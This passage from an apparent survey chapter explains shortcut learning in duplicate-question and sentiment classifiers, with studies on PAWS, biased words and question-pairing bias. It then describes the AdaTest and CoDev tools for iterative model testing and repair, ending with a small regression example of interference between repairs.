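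In *Out of Order*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020) tested more directly whether models ignore word order. They took QQP pairs that fine-tuned models had classified correctly, half of them duplicates, and shuffled the words of one question. "How can smoking marijuana give you lung cancer?" became "marijuana can cancer How you smoking give lung?" The models gave the same answer as before on 83% of the pairs.

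Some of those answers should stay the same, since scrambling a question does not turn a non-duplicate pair into a duplicate. But even if the models kept every "not duplicate" answer, they must also have kept "duplicate" for about two thirds of the scrambled duplicates. Pham and colleagues found that 87% of the answers stayed the same when they instead swapped two nouns, which leaves the grammar intact but often changes the meaning.

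### Why a few hundred counterexamples matter

Among QQP's 364,000 training pairs, Tu and colleagues counted 247 non-duplicates in which both questions have exactly the same words. A model that got all 247 wrong would lose only 0.07 percentage points of training accuracy, so minimising the average loss does little to make it learn word order.

These few pairs still had a large effect. Tu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on QQP together with three natural language inference datasets, which raised its accuracy on PAWS from 36.1% to 45.9%. When they removed 228 of the counterexamples and trained again, accuracy fell to 38.2%. Removing 228 random QQP pairs lowered it only to 44.3%. So most of the benefit of the extra datasets depended on fewer than one in a thousand of the QQP pairs. Accuracy on QQP itself was 91.3% in all three versions trained with the extra datasets.

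The extra datasets also had counterexamples, but these mattered much less. Removing 727 of them from MNLI lowered accuracy on PAWS to 44.3%, compared with 45.0% after removing 727 random MNLI pairs. Tu and colleagues conclude that the additional training helped BERT learn from the exceptions in QQP. In their experiments, neither pre-training nor extra tasks let models handle patterns missing from the training data.

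The number of counterexamples a model needs depends on the pattern. Tu and colleagues fine-tuned models on about 12,000 examples from each of two tests. Accuracy on the MNLI overlap test, whose sentences follow a handful of templates, quickly reached 100%. On PAWS, where sentences are longer and more varied, accuracy climbed slowly to around 90%. The PAWS training set adds roughly 8,000 counterexamples to the 247 in QQP, and Zhang, Baldridge and He found that BERT was still improving when they had used them all. A developer who writes a few dozen corrected examples may therefore fix one pattern and barely affect another.

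### What a model learns from PAWS

The AdaTest experiments in the next section also use PAWS to check a repaired model. A high PAWS score rules out the shortcut "same words, so duplicate", but the model could have learned another shortcut in its place.

Yu and Ettinger (2021), in *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Composition in Transformers*, found a candidate shortcut in how far a word moves in the swap. They count how many positions the first swapped word moved and divide by the length of the longer question. Between "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?", the word "bad" moves from third place to sixth, which gives 3/6, or 0.50. When "study" and "job" are exchanged in "What should I prefer study or job?", "study" moves two places out of seven, which gives 0.29. The first pair differs in meaning and the second does not. Across PAWS as a whole, short moves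 likewise tend to go with duplicates and long moves with non-duplicates.

A classifier that received only this distance scored 71.3% on PAWS. About 69% of the pairs are non-duplicates, so answering "not duplicate" every time would do nearly as well, though Yu and Ettinger regard 71.3% as strong performance. RoBERTa scored 90.8% after training on PAWS, so it must have used more than the distance.

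Yu and Ettinger's stronger evidence comes from two-word phrases. If PAWS taught models how words combine into meanings, a model trained on it should also do better on phrases such as "law school" and "school law". Yu and Ettinger compared the similarity of five models' representations of such phrases with people's similarity ratings. For most of the models, training on PAWS slightly weakened the match at many layers. Accuracy stayed just above chance on a second test, which involved judging whether two phrases with half their words in common were paraphrases. Both tests use a model's internal representations of two-word phrases, so they do not show how it would handle whole questions.

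In *PARAPHRASUS*, Michail, Clematide and Opitz (2024) tested models on whole sentences. They fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual relative of RoBERTa, on the Wikipedia part of PAWS and compared it with Llama 3 8B, which received only an instruction. On a multilingual version of PAWS, the fine-tuned model had an error rate of 15.2%, compared with 44.7% for Llama. But the fine-tuned model did worse on sentence pairs that people had rated as no more than moderately similar. It called 46.6% of them paraphrases, while Llama called 12.9% paraphrases.

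Michail and colleagues suspect a Clever Hans effect but could not determine its cause. One possible cause is that the model saw hardly any ordinary non-paraphrases, because almost every PAWS pair has high word overlap. Replacing one sentence with a random one in a quarter of the non-paraphrases lowered the average error over all their tests only from 27.5% to 26.3%, and doing so in three quarters of them raised it to 36.8%. A model trained on both QQP and PAWS also sees ordinary pairs, so it might avoid this problem.

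Zhang, Baldridge and He ran into a similar side effect while building the dataset. In about 8% of the corpus's pairs, the two sentences are identical, because annotators sometimes corrected a swapped sentence back to the original. They kept these pairs in the training data because without them a trained model would give low similarity scores to two copies of the same sentence. Adding thousands of near-identical non-duplicates to correct one shortcut can thus teach a model to treat near-identical questions as different.

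### Words tied to one answer

Single words can also become shortcuts in this task. In *Less Learn Shortcut*, Du, Yan and colleagues (2022) studied LCQMC, a Chinese dataset with 238,766 training pairs of questions. They call a word biased if it occurs in at least three pairs and at least 80% of those pairs have the same label. The word for "handy", for example, occurs in 35 pairs, of which 33 are duplicates. By this definition, 27% of the words are biased, and 41% of the training pairs contain at least one.

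Some of these links probably arose by chance because the words occur in so few pairs. About 58% of the training pairs are duplicates, so if a word occurs in exactly three pairs, all three would have the same label by chance about 27% of the time.

To find out whether models use these words, Du, Yan and colleagues applied LIME, which masks words in the input to estimate how much each contributes to the prediction. On two of three test sets, the biased words ranked among the four largest contributors about 80% of the time, much more often than random words did. On the third, which comes from a voice assistant, the figure was 68%.

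The effect on the models' answers was less consistent. On the voice-assistant questions, models leaned more strongly towards "duplicate" when a word tied to that label was the largest contributor. Words tied to "not duplicate" seemed to have no such effect, but among pairs that were almost identical, the models did lean towards "not duplicate". Du, Yan and colleagues suggest that word overlap had hidden the effect. If two questions share few words, the low overlap already pushes a model towards "not duplicate", so a biased word changes little. A tester who checked one shortcut at a time could therefore miss a shortcut hidden by another.

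Their remedy gives less weight to training pairs that contain biased words, and reduces the weight more when the link is stronger. It also accounts for cases where a word and the overlap point to different labels. On DuQM, a set of questions designed to be difficult, BERT's accuracy rose from 68.0% to 69.2% and RoBERTa's from 72.9% to 74.2%. Both also improved slightly on the ordinary LCQMC test. The gains are small, which fits the mixed evidence about how much these words affect the answers.

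### Which questions appear together

QQP has another shortcut that doesn't depend on the text of the questions. In *Selection Bias Explorations and Debias Methods for Natural Language Sentence Matching Datasets*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2019) used a classifier to predict the labels from only three counts for each pair: how often the first question occurs in the dataset, how often the second does, and how many other questions are paired with both. The classifier scored 79.6% on a test in which half the pairs were duplicates. A classifier with 15 features of the text, including word overlap, scored 68.2%, and an LSTM given the text of the questions scored 82.6%.

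The third count alone gave an accuracy of 79.7%. To see how this can happen, suppose questions A, B and C all ask how to lose weight, and the dataset pairs each of them with the other two. Any two of them then have the third as a common partner. Question D asks how to gain muscle and appears only once, paired with A as a non-duplicate. A and D have no common partner, so counting common partners gives the right label for all four pairs.

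The way Quora built its dataset may let models use how often a question occurs as a shortcut. Quora says its first sample had too many duplicates, so it added pairs of related questions as non-duplicates. Zhang, Bai and colleagues suspect that many of the added questions occur only a few times in the dataset. They found that two frequent questions tend to be duplicates, while a frequent question and a rare one tend not to be.

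A text model never receives these counts, but it can still pick up the pattern. Zhang, Bai and colleagues trained an LSTM on QQP and paired each of 517,970 training questions with itself. Every pair was therefore a duplicate, but the model rejected about 10.5% of them and gave lower scores to questions that occurred only once in the dataset. The model may have memorised some questions, or frequent and rare questions may differ in topic or wording. The experiment does not distinguish these explanations. It also used an older network, so it does not show how strongly a fine-tuned language model would rely on the same pattern.

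To counter the bias, the researchers gave more weight to pairs whose labels the counts fail to predict. In the simplest version, each pair's weight is

weight = 1 / (probability of the pair's actual label, estimated from the counts alone)

Suppose that 90 of 100 pairs with certain counts are duplicates. Each duplicate gets a weight of 1/0.9, or about 1.11, and each non-duplicate gets 1/0.1, or 10. Each group then has a total weight of 100, so the counts no longer favour either label. On a test set weighted this way, the accuracy of the classifier that used only the counts fell from 79.6% to 54.4%, close to the 51.6% for always giving the more common answer.

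The table compares the LSTM with and without these weights during training.

| Test | Ordinary training | Weighted training |
|---|---|---|
| QQP, ordinary test | 84.0% | 82.9% |
| QQP, weighted test | 78.8% | 80.1% |
| Each question paired with itself | 89.5% | 92.6% |
| MSRP (sentence pairs from the web) | 51.9% | 56.8% |
| SICK (sentence pairs rated for similarity) | 65.0% | 66.1% |

Weighted training lowered the score on the ordinary test and raised it on all the others, as one would expect if part of the original score came from the shortcut. The improvement on MSRP is not very impressive, because about two thirds of its pairs are paraphrases and both models did worse than always answering "paraphrase" would. The method also requires knowing which counts to correct for.

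Adding PAWS to the training data does not remove this shortcut. A model can learn about word order from the new pairs, but the original QQP pairs keep the same labels and the same partners. The QQP test set has the same collection pattern, so using the shortcut still improves a model's score there. PAWS was designed to vary word order, not how often a question occurs. BERT's rise from 33.5% to 85.0% on PAWS is therefore good evidence that it relied less on word overlap, but does not show whether it also relied on how Quora had paired the questions.

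## AdaTest: repeated testing and repair of the same model

PAWS corrects one shortcut that researchers had already identified. Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022), in *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*, describe AdaTest, a tool for finding failures that nobody has listed in advance. A person and a large language model work together to find failures in the model being tested, and the person fine-tunes the tested model on them. They then search again, because a repair can introduce a new shortcut.

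### CheckList: one behaviour at a time

AdaTest builds on CheckList, a testing method that Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, adapted from software engineering. The tester picks a capability, such as handling negation or names, and writes up to three types of test for it:

- **Minimum functionality tests** are simple inputs with known answers. "The food is not poor" should not come out as negative.
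- **Invariance tests** change something that should not matter. Replacing one city with another in a tweet to an airline should leave the predicted sentiment the same.
- **Directional tests** make a change with a known effect. Adding "You are lame" to a tweet should not make the prediction more positive.

The software generates test sentences in bulk from templates. For example, it writes 60 sentences from "I {negation} {positive verb} the {thing}" by combining three negations, four verbs and five nouns. The tester then looks at the share the model gets wrong.

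CheckList found failures that ordinary tests had missed. BERT fine-tuned on SST-2 correctly classified 91.5% of the validation sentences containing a negation, but it failed on 74% of template sentences such as "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great". RoBERTa scored 93.9% on the same validation sentences and failed on 30% of the template sentences. On QQP, a model should label "How can I become more optimistic?" and "How can I become less pessimistic?" as duplicates. RoBERTa failed on every pair of this kind and BERT failed on 69%.

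A template covers only the cases its author thought of. Three commercial sentiment services correctly labelled statements such as "I am a black woman" neutral, but Ribeiro and colleagues warned that passing these simple tests did not show that the services were fair. Ribeiro and Lundberg later started AdaTest with a few of CheckList's identity statements. After one round of suggestions, they found that Microsoft's service, one of the three, labelled "I am a racial minority" negative.

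### The inner loop: searching for failures

AdaTest sorts tests into topics and subtopics. Each test has a failure score, such as the probability that the model gives to the wrong label. One round of the search has four steps:

1. **Choose examples.** The software picks about seven tests from the topic. It favours tests that the model fails or nearly fails, but adds some randomness and avoids picking tests that are too alike.
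2. **Generate new tests.** GPT-3, a large language model from 2020, continues the list, typically with 25 to 150 suggestions.
3. **Score them.** The software runs the suggestions through the model under test and sorts them by failure score.
4. **Select.** A person reads the top few and accepts the valid ones. "I am tired of being silenced" would score high in a search for neutral statements wrongly labelled negative, but the person should reject it because it really is negative.

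The accepted tests go into the next prompt, so the suggestions move towards inputs that the model gets wrong. One tester's series began with "This is not good", which a commercial sentiment model gave a 0% chance of being positive. That probability rose to 28% for "I didn't think the pizza was any good", 60% for the same remark about Thai escargot, and 94% for "I didn't think the eggs were very good".

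In a study, ten people with a background in machine learning found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as with CheckList. Some failures depended on tiny differences in wording. For example, the commercial model labelled "I really liked this place" positive but "I really like this place" neutral. A template with only the past tense would have missed this failure.

### The outer loop: a repair that went too far

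Once the tester has found enough failures, the outer loop begins. The tester fine-tunes the model on the failed tests, mixed with some of the original training data to preserve its performance on the original task. Because the model has now been trained on those tests, the tester can no longer use them to check whether the repair worked, and so runs the inner loop again on the repaired model.

Ribeiro and Lundberg illustrate this with a RoBERTa-Large model that labels sentences positive, neutral or negative. It wrongly labelled statements such as "I am an undocumented new hire" negative. After it was fine-tuned on these failures, it passed the tests. But the next search showed that it now often labelled sentences about immigration neutral even when they expressed a strong opinion. For example, it labelled "I oppose the Muslim ban" neutral, but the testers wanted it labelled negative.

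The first set of corrections fit both the rule that a sentence is not negative merely because it mentions immigration and the rule that every sentence about immigration is neutral. Suppose the set had 20 neutral sentences about immigration. Both rules would get all 20 right. If the tester then added 20 sentences criticising immigration policies, the second rule would get only 20 of the 40 right, and fine-tuning would push the model away from it. Ribeiro and Lundberg did add such sentences, and after the second repair the model classified both neutral and critical sentences correctly.

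The example also shows that the repairs depend on the tester's judgement. Microsoft explains in its account of AdaTest that "neutral" would be wrong for a model meant to detect whether someone is for or against something. A tester with a different purpose might accept "neutral" for "I oppose the Muslim ban" and never make the second repair.

### "More patient" and "less irritable"

The duplicate-question model overcorrected in a similar way. One of CheckList's test topics has pairs such as "How do I become more patient" and "How do I become less irritable", which are duplicates. A model might learn to answer "duplicate" whenever "more" is in the first question and "less" is in the second. Ribeiro and colleagues anticipated this and also included pairs in the opposite order.

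Other shortcuts fit both orders. The table shows the results of applying two of them to five pairs of questions that all begin "How do I become". The first rule labels a pair "duplicate" if the two adjectives are opposites, and the second does so if one question has "more" and the other has "less".

| Pair | Correct answer | Opposite adjectives | One "more", one "less" |
|---|---|---|---|
| more patient / less irritable | duplicate | right | right |
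| less patient / more irritable | duplicate | right | right |
| more patient / more irritable | not duplicate | wrong | right |
| more British / less American | not duplicate | right | wrong |
| more patient / less patient | not duplicate | right | wrong |

The repair data contained only pairs like those in the top two rows, and both shortcuts give the right answer on all such pairs. After training on this data, the model labeled pairs with "more" and two opposite adjectives as duplicates, as well as unrelated pairs such as "more British" and "less American". It may have learned a broader rule than either one in the table, for example that any two questions about becoming more or less of something are duplicates.

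CheckList's suite has no topic for either of these errors, but it has one for pairs such as "more patient" and "less patient". Ribeiro and Lundberg report that similar shortcuts made models fail that topic. A developer who reran only the suite could therefore have seen one symptom of the problem or none, depending on which shortcut the model had learned.

### The repair experiment

To test the method more broadly, Ribeiro and Lundberg fine-tuned one RoBERTa-Large model on QQP and another on a three-label version of SST. They ran each model on CheckList's test topics and counted a topic as failed if the model got more than 20% of its tests wrong. The QQP model failed 22 of 53 topics, and the sentiment model failed 11 of 39.

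They chose six topics with high failure rates for each task and prepared two sets of corrections:

- **CheckList data:** 50 examples from each topic's existing templates.
- **AdaTest data:** five starting examples per topic, followed by repeated testing and repair until new failures became hard to find. This took an average of 2.83 rounds per QQP topic and 3.83 per sentiment topic, and produced about 42 and 56 tests per topic.

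In each case they fine-tuned on an equal mix of corrections and original training data, then counted how many topics in the whole suite went from failing to passing, or from passing to failing, by a statistically significant amount. In the vast majority of cases, the AdaTest data fixed the chosen topics and some others without breaking any. The CheckList data often broke topics that the model had passed.

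The table shows accuracy after repairing all six topics. The validation sets are in-distribution tests, and DynaSent is a separate sentiment dataset designed to be difficult.

| Test | Before repair | CheckList data | AdaTest data |
|---|---|---|---|
| QQP validation | 91.9% | 91.0% | 91.1% |
| PAWS | 44.4% | 32.9% | 53.8% |
| SST validation | 76.8% | 76.3% | 75.8% |
| DynaSent | 62.0% | 63.0% | 67.0% |

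The PAWS result is good evidence that repeated repair did more than teach the model to pass particular tests, because the model had not trained on any PAWS pairs. About 250 corrections raised its PAWS accuracy by 9.4 points, while the CheckList data lowered it by 11.5. A third set of corrections, several thousand edited QQP pairs from the Polyjuice system, also lowered it, to 37.8%. On the ordinary QQP test, repeated repair added about eight errors per thousand pairs.

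A score of 53.8% is still low. If the pairs came from the Quora part of PAWS, 69% of them were non-duplicates. If the model also recognised about 95% of the duplicates, as the large RoBERTa tested by Bandel and colleagues did, it correctly rejected about 22% of the non-duplicates before repair, 35% after AdaTest and 5% after the CheckList data. On those assumptions, the repaired model still labelled nearly two thirds of the non-duplicates as duplicates, which suggests that it continued to rely heavily on word overlap. The repairs could still have been successful, because the tester had stopped when failures became hard to find in six topics, not in every kind of question.

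The count of repaired topics also does not rule out remaining failures. In the comparison with Polyjuice, AdaTest fixed 11 of the 22 QQP topics that had failed at the start and broke none. The 20% threshold is fairly lenient, too. A topic whose error rate rose from 2% to 18% would not count as broken, and one whose error rate fell from 60% to 15% would count as fixed, although the model still failed about one test in seven. Ribeiro and Lundberg report that other thresholds, such as 10%, did not change how the methods compared.

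### Why one round tends to break other topics

CheckList's templates produce very similar sentences, which is probably part of the reason, but not all of it. Ribeiro and Lundberg also fine-tuned models on AdaTest data from the first round only, which was more varied than the templates, and this also tended to cause failures on other topics. Using up to 500 CheckList examples per topic, instead of 50, gave similar results.

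Later rounds add examples that contradict the rule the model has just learned. First-round corrections all come from one kind of failure, so they tend to share both a surface feature and an answer, as the immigration sentences did. Fine-tuning can then lower the loss by making the model give that answer wherever the feature appears, including in other topics. The inputs on which this new rule is wrong then become high-scoring failures, which are easier for the inner loop to find. The second round of corrections therefore tends to include the exceptions missing from the first.

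Ribeiro and Lundberg hypothesize that other methods of adding edited examples often help so little for the same reason: the examples do not target cases where the data leave the right behaviour unspecified. In their experiments, the first rounds often lowered overall performance or left it unchanged, and it improved only after later rounds specified the behaviour more fully. The first-round experiment supports the hypothesis, but the later rounds also added more examples, which could account for some of the difference.

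Luz de Araujo and Roth (2023) provide independent evidence for the risk in *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning*. They fine-tuned models on test suites for sentiment, duplicate questions and reading comprehension, repeatedly leaving one behaviour out of the training data to see how the model handled it. CheckList's sentiment suite, for instance, tests whether changing a person's name alters the prediction, but has no such test for the names of organisations, so a model could learn to ignore people's names and still react to a company's name.

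They found that models improved greatly on the behaviours they had trained on, even when the individual test cases were new, but could get worse on the omitted behaviours and on ordinary data. Some models learned trivial solutions that passed the tests but failed catastrophically on ordinary data. Mixing ordinary examples into the fine-tuning data prevented this and also improved results on the omitted behaviours. AdaTest uses such a mix, but so did the CheckList repairs that broke other topics, so mixing alone does not ensure that a repair leaves other behaviours intact.

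### A team that thought it had fixed its model

Ribeiro and Lundberg also tried AdaTest with a team at a large software company. The team was building a model to detect tasks in emails and meeting notes, such as "I will run the experiment tomorrow". According to Microsoft, the team had spent three months on the model. It had collected and labelled data, searched for failures with CheckList and used GPT-3 to write corrections.

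Two members of the team tested the model with AdaTest for an hour. They found many failures they had not known about, including some in areas they believed they had fixed. For instance, the model still labelled "John will wait for the decision" as a task, although the team had already worked on false alarms about waiting. The team had used CheckList to test whether changing a name altered the prediction, but had never tried pronouns. With AdaTest, they found that the model could treat "Karen will implement the feature" and "I will implement the feature" differently.

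One member then spent about three hours repairing the model, and the early repairs again overcorrected. The model had been missing tasks in the passive voice, such as "the experiment will be run next week". After fine-tuning on such examples, it began to label plain facts as tasks, such as "the event will be attended by the dean". The tester found this in the next round and corrected it.

The table compares F1 scores on two new datasets from sources that the team had not used for training.

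| Model | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Before either set of corrections | 51.4 | 54.4 |
| With the team's own GPT-3 corrections | 65.6 | 66.0 |
| With AdaTest corrections | 77.3 | 76.5 |

The team's own corrections had helped, so it had some reason to think its debugging had worked. But after seeing several repairs go wrong, it concluded that its earlier GPT-3 data had almost certainly introduced shortcuts too. The team had used the same language model as AdaTest, so access to GPT-3 does not explain the difference. The comparison covers only one team, though, and it used AdaTest last, when it already knew the task well.

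### Earlier debugging with explanations

In much of the research on debugging text models before AdaTest, people inspected explanations of a model's predictions. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2021) survey 15 such studies in *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models*. In the common procedure they describe, the software shows which words or training examples influenced a prediction, a person marks what should not have mattered, and the developer updates the model.

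In a 2016 experiment from the survey, crowd workers saw the words that most influenced each of ten predictions by a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts by topic. They marked words unrelated to the topic. The researchers deleted those words from the training data, retrained the classifier and repeated the process. The classifier worked better on other data after each of three rounds.

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni caution that many such experiments are too easy. The bugs are often so obvious that simple text processing, such as deleting punctuation or names, would remove them. Five of the 15 studies used the same newsgroup dataset, and only two used pre-trained language models such as BERT. They also warn of "local decision pitfalls", in which changes that improve individual predictions make the model worse overall.

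The phrase comes from Wu, Weld and Heer's *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning* (2019). They asked 25 people with machine-learning experience to improve a film-review classifier by deciding which words it should ignore. The classifier was an older type that combines many decision trees. Each participant judged 56 words, one at a time, and could see how the classifier would score on 100 reviews with and without each word.

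The average F1 score on those 100 reviews rose from 0.767 to 0.807, but on 2,500 reviews whose results the participants never saw, it fell from 0.774 to 0.763. The drop was not statistically significant, but the improvement did not carry over. Wu and colleagues then simulated such decisions 97,200 times, with different datasets, classifiers and strategies. On average, none of the strategies helped reliably. The changes tended to help slightly when the classifier was built from 500 texts and to hurt when it was built from 5,000.

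AdaTest avoids some of this problem. Users add examples instead of removing words, so the model can learn that a word matters in one context but not in another. They also get new tests after every repair, while the participants in the 2019 study kept looking at scores on the same 100 reviews. Ribeiro and Lundberg's strongest results come from tests outside the loop, such as PAWS and the team's two new datasets. Without such tests, AdaTest users are in much the same position as those participants, because they can see progress only on the topic being repaired.

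### When the loop stops

Ribeiro and Lundberg stopped repairing a topic when finding failures became "qualitatively difficult". They did not require the model to pass a set number of tests or stay below a set failure rate. Failures can become hard to find because few remain or because the search is in the wrong place, and this stopping rule does not distinguish between those cases.

The AdaTest experiments show how much the difficulty of finding failures depends on the search method. A bilingual speaker with no technical background tested a commercial system that identifies people's names in text. Without suggestions from a language model, the tester found no failures. With AdaTest, the same tester found 16, including cases in which the system mistook organisations, products and a dog for people. Anyone who had stopped after the unaided search would have concluded that failures were very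 hard to find.

Tests that expose a weakness in one model may miss it in another. The immigration tests developed on Microsoft's sentiment service produced no failures on Google's, but one more round of suggestions produced "I am an immigrant myself", which Google's service labelled negative. Amazon's service then passed the enlarged set, but another round turned up related failures, such as "I am a DREAMer".

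The failures that AdaTest finds depend on the tester as well as the software. Ribeiro and Lundberg asked 24 people without technical training to write political statements that a moderation model would wrongly label toxic. Other raters were about twice as likely to confirm that a statement was realistic when the participant wrote from their own political perspective as when they wrote from the other side's. A tester may therefore stop finding valid failures in a topic only because they do not know how the people concerned would write.

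Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues later noted in *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (2023) that AdaTest still relies on its user to come up with tests and topics, and that its suggestions are likely to lack diversity. *Beyond Testers' Biases* (2023) observes that testers tend to explore ideas close to those they have already tried. Both tendencies could make a topic look finished when the search has covered only part of it.

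The mixed rule from the Ana Marsh example, which uses the director's name only when the opinion is hedged, would be particularly hard to find this way. If a tester started with plainly worded reviews, the name would not raise their failure scores, so nothing would steer the search towards hedged reviews. The tester would find the shortcut only if GPT-3 happened to suggest a hedged review or the tester thought to try one.

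Ribeiro and Lundberg acknowledge that AdaTest may have introduced new bugs that neither CheckList's suite nor their other test sets caught. According to Microsoft's account, the loop does not guarantee that no other shortcut remains, though in the developers' experience a few rounds drastically reduce the number of bugs that repairs introduce. That reduction doesn't show how many of the model's original shortcuts survive in topics nobody tested. Khani and Ribeiro (2023), in *Collaborative Development of NLP models*, searched the six repaired QQP topics again and still found failures.

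## CoDev: new bugs in models that had passed debugging

Khani and Ribeiro searched AdaTest's six repaired duplicate-question topics with a different tool, CoDev, and quickly found about five further kinds of bug in each. Ribeiro had also helped to create AdaTest, so the result does not come from a rival team. (The published version of the paper, by Khani and Ribeiro, in *Collaborative Alignment of NLP models*, calls the tool CoAlign.)

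### How CoDev searches

CoDev compares two models. The global model trains on the original data and on the examples from every topic. The local model is a small, quick model that trains on one topic only. Khani and Ribeiro expect a few examples to be enough for a fairly good local model, because a single topic is much simpler than the whole task. The search then has four steps:

1. The user writes and labels a few examples, and the software trains the local model on them.
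2. As in AdaTest, GPT-3 writes more examples like those in its prompt. Here the prompt favours examples on which the two models disagree, which steers GPT-3 towards further disagreements.
3. The user labels a batch of the new texts, again chosen mostly from the disagreements, and rejects any that do not belong to the topic.
4. The software updates both models. The loop repeats until a round adds no new examples.

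When the global and local models disagree, at least one of them is wrong, so each label corrects at least one model. An error in the global model means it has not yet learned the topic, while an error in the local model means the user's examples have not yet made clear what the user wants.

Khani and Ribeiro tried this with four people, three of whom knew nothing about AI. One of them wanted a sentiment model to handle statements about Islam correctly. The global model got all of this person's starting examples right, so a tester with only those examples would have found no bugs. But in the first round, the global model labelled "Alice practices Islam daily" negative and the local model labelled "Alice is a radical Islamist" neutral, and the user considered both labels wrong. After five to seven rounds, the remaining disagreements were mostly about sentences that the users did not know how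 to label.

### What AdaTest had missed

For the duplicate-question test, Khani and Ribeiro used a RoBERTa-Large model with 92.2% accuracy on the QQP validation set. They started CoDev from the examples AdaTest had produced for each of the six topics. The table shows four of the bugs they found, from two of the topics. In the first topic, both questions begin "How can I become".

| Topic | Pair | Model's answer | Correct answer |
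|---|---|---|---|
| "Positive" means "not negative" | a mysterious person / someone with no mystery | duplicate | not duplicate |
| "Positive" means "not negative" | a blind person / someone who has lost his vision | not duplicate | duplicate |
| An added modifier changes the question | Is he an artist? / the same, with "among other people" | not duplicate | duplicate |
| An added modifier changes the question | Is Joe Bennett a famous court case? / the same, with "American" | duplicate | not duplicate |

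The "mysterious" error looks like a shortcut the model learned from the repair. Typical pairs in the topic match "a positive person" with "a person who is not negative". A model could get these right by answering "duplicate" whenever one question has an adjective and the other has a negation, but that rule gives the wrong answer for "no mystery". In the "blind" error, the model misses a duplicate whose wording is unlike the training examples. Khani and Ribeiro classify this error as overfitting. Each topic has both false duplicates and missed duplicates, so adding more examples of only one label would not fix both.

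Khani and Ribeiro report many failures within each kind of bug but no failure rate, so it is unclear how often an ordinary user would encounter one. CoDev may also have found some of the bugs because the search went on longer, not because it searches better. Either way, AdaTest's users had stopped debugging while failures remained that another method could find quickly.

### Interference between repairs

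Fixing a model's answers on one topic can change its answers on another, which Khani and Ribeiro call interference. They distinguish this from literal disagreement, in which two users want different labels for the same sentence. CoDev can reveal literal disagreements, but people have to resolve them.

To catch interference, CoDev keeps the local model from every finished topic. After each new repair, it compares the global model with all of these local models, and only new disagreements need labels. It also compares the repaired model with the original and adds back the original training examples on which the two differ most. Software engineers call this kind of check regression testing, which means rerunning old tests after changing a program.

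Khani and Ribeiro then measured interference on two pairs of topics that AdaTest had reported as fixed. In one pair, the topics conflict. The original covers questions that keep their meaning when "positive" becomes "not negative", and the new one covers questions whose meaning changes when a word such as "accredited" is added. In the other pair, the topics are similar. The original covers synonyms, and the new one covers the equivalence of "less X" and "more" of X's opposite.

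For each tool, the researchers fine-tuned one model on the original topic's data and another on data from both the original topic and the new one. They then generated new inputs for the original topic and labelled 50 on which the two models disagreed. An answer counts as broken if adding the new topic's data changed it from right to wrong, and as fixed if it changed from wrong to right.

| New topic | Data from | Broken | Fixed |
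|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting | AdaTest | 24 of 50 | 2 of 50 |
| Conflicting | CoDev | 7 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| Similar | AdaTest | 18 of 50 | 18 of 50 |
| Similar | CoDev | 9 of 50 | 20 of 50 |

The counts do not add up to 50 because Khani and Ribeiro left out inputs that were invalid, off-topic or unclear. For the conflicting topic, AdaTest's data broke twelve times as many answers as it fixed, while CoDev's data broke and fixed nearly equal numbers. For the similar topic, CoDev's data fixed more answers than it broke.

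These figures are shares of the disagreements, not of all inputs. If the two models disagreed on 2% of inputs, 24 broken answers out of 50 would mean that the repair broke about 1% of all answers. If they disagreed on 20%, it would have broken nearly 10%. The experiment therefore shows whether the changes were mostly good or bad, but not what share of all answers they broke. CoDev's data also broke some answers, even though CoDev checks for interference.

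### Starting from biased examples

A user's first examples may contain a spurious correlation. Khani and Ribeiro simulated this with Amazon reviews that contain "battery life" or "my skin". In the biased set, every "battery life" review was positive and every "my skin" review was negative. The full set had no such restriction.

The researchers began with a BERT model fine-tuned on reviews containing the word "install". CoDev started from ten biased reviews and added ten examples in each of five rounds. A larger model supplied the labels in place of a user. It had been trained on Amazon reviews of all kinds and was 98.6% accurate. For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned the same BERT model on an equal number of random reviews from the biased set.

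| Model | Accuracy on the biased set | Accuracy on the full set |
|---|---|---|
| Before either addition | 86.7% | 82.6% |
| With random biased reviews | 98.6% | 80.7% |
| With CoDev | 94.9% | 94.5% |

A developer who could test only on the biased set would have chosen the wrong model. Training on random reviews raised accuracy on that set by about 12 points but lowered it on the full set by 2. If half of the full set followed the biased pattern, the model trained on random reviews would have been right on about 63% of the other half, and the CoDev model on about 94%.

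CoDev did well because its two models had learned from different reviews. The local model had learned from biased reviews to associate skin with negative sentiment and batteries with positive sentiment, while the base model had learned from reviews about installing things. The two models disagreed on reviews that broke the local model's pattern, so GPT-3 began to write more of them, and the labels for those reviews corrected the local model.

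Khani and Ribeiro also tested disagreement for choosing examples from an existing collection, without GPT-3. One topic was the rule of inference by which "All cats like tuna" implies "All small cats like tuna". A RoBERTa-Large model with 93.5% accuracy on its ordinary inference test scored only 23.5% on this topic. It learned the rule faster from examples chosen by disagreement than from random examples or the ones it was least sure about. When Khani and Ribeiro taught it this rule together with its mirror image, average accuracy was 91.9% with disagreement, 91.6% with the least certain examples and 89.6% with random ones. Most of the advantage in the biased-review experiment therefore probably came from GPT-3 writing reviews that the biased set did not contain.

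### A regression with three features

Khani and Ribeiro use a small regression to show how adding a correct example can cause an error elsewhere. The model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃. If several sets of weights fit the data, the model uses the one with the smallest sum of squares, as ordinary gradient descent tends to do in linear regression.

In the user's topic, the first two features are always equal. The only example so far is [1, 1, 0], labelled 2. The local model therefore needs w₁ + w₂ = 2, and the smallest weights that satisfy this are [1, 1, 0]. The original data also has one example, [0, 1, 1], labelled 2. The global model has to fit both:

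w₁ + w₂ = 2

w₂ + w₃ = 2

So w₁ and w₃ both equal 2 − w₂, and the sum of squares is 2(2 − w₂)² + w₂². This is smallest when w₂ = 4/3, which gives the weights [2/3, 4/3, 2/3]. The global model correctly predicts 2 for both examples, but it now gives the third feature a weight of 2/3, while the local model gives it none.

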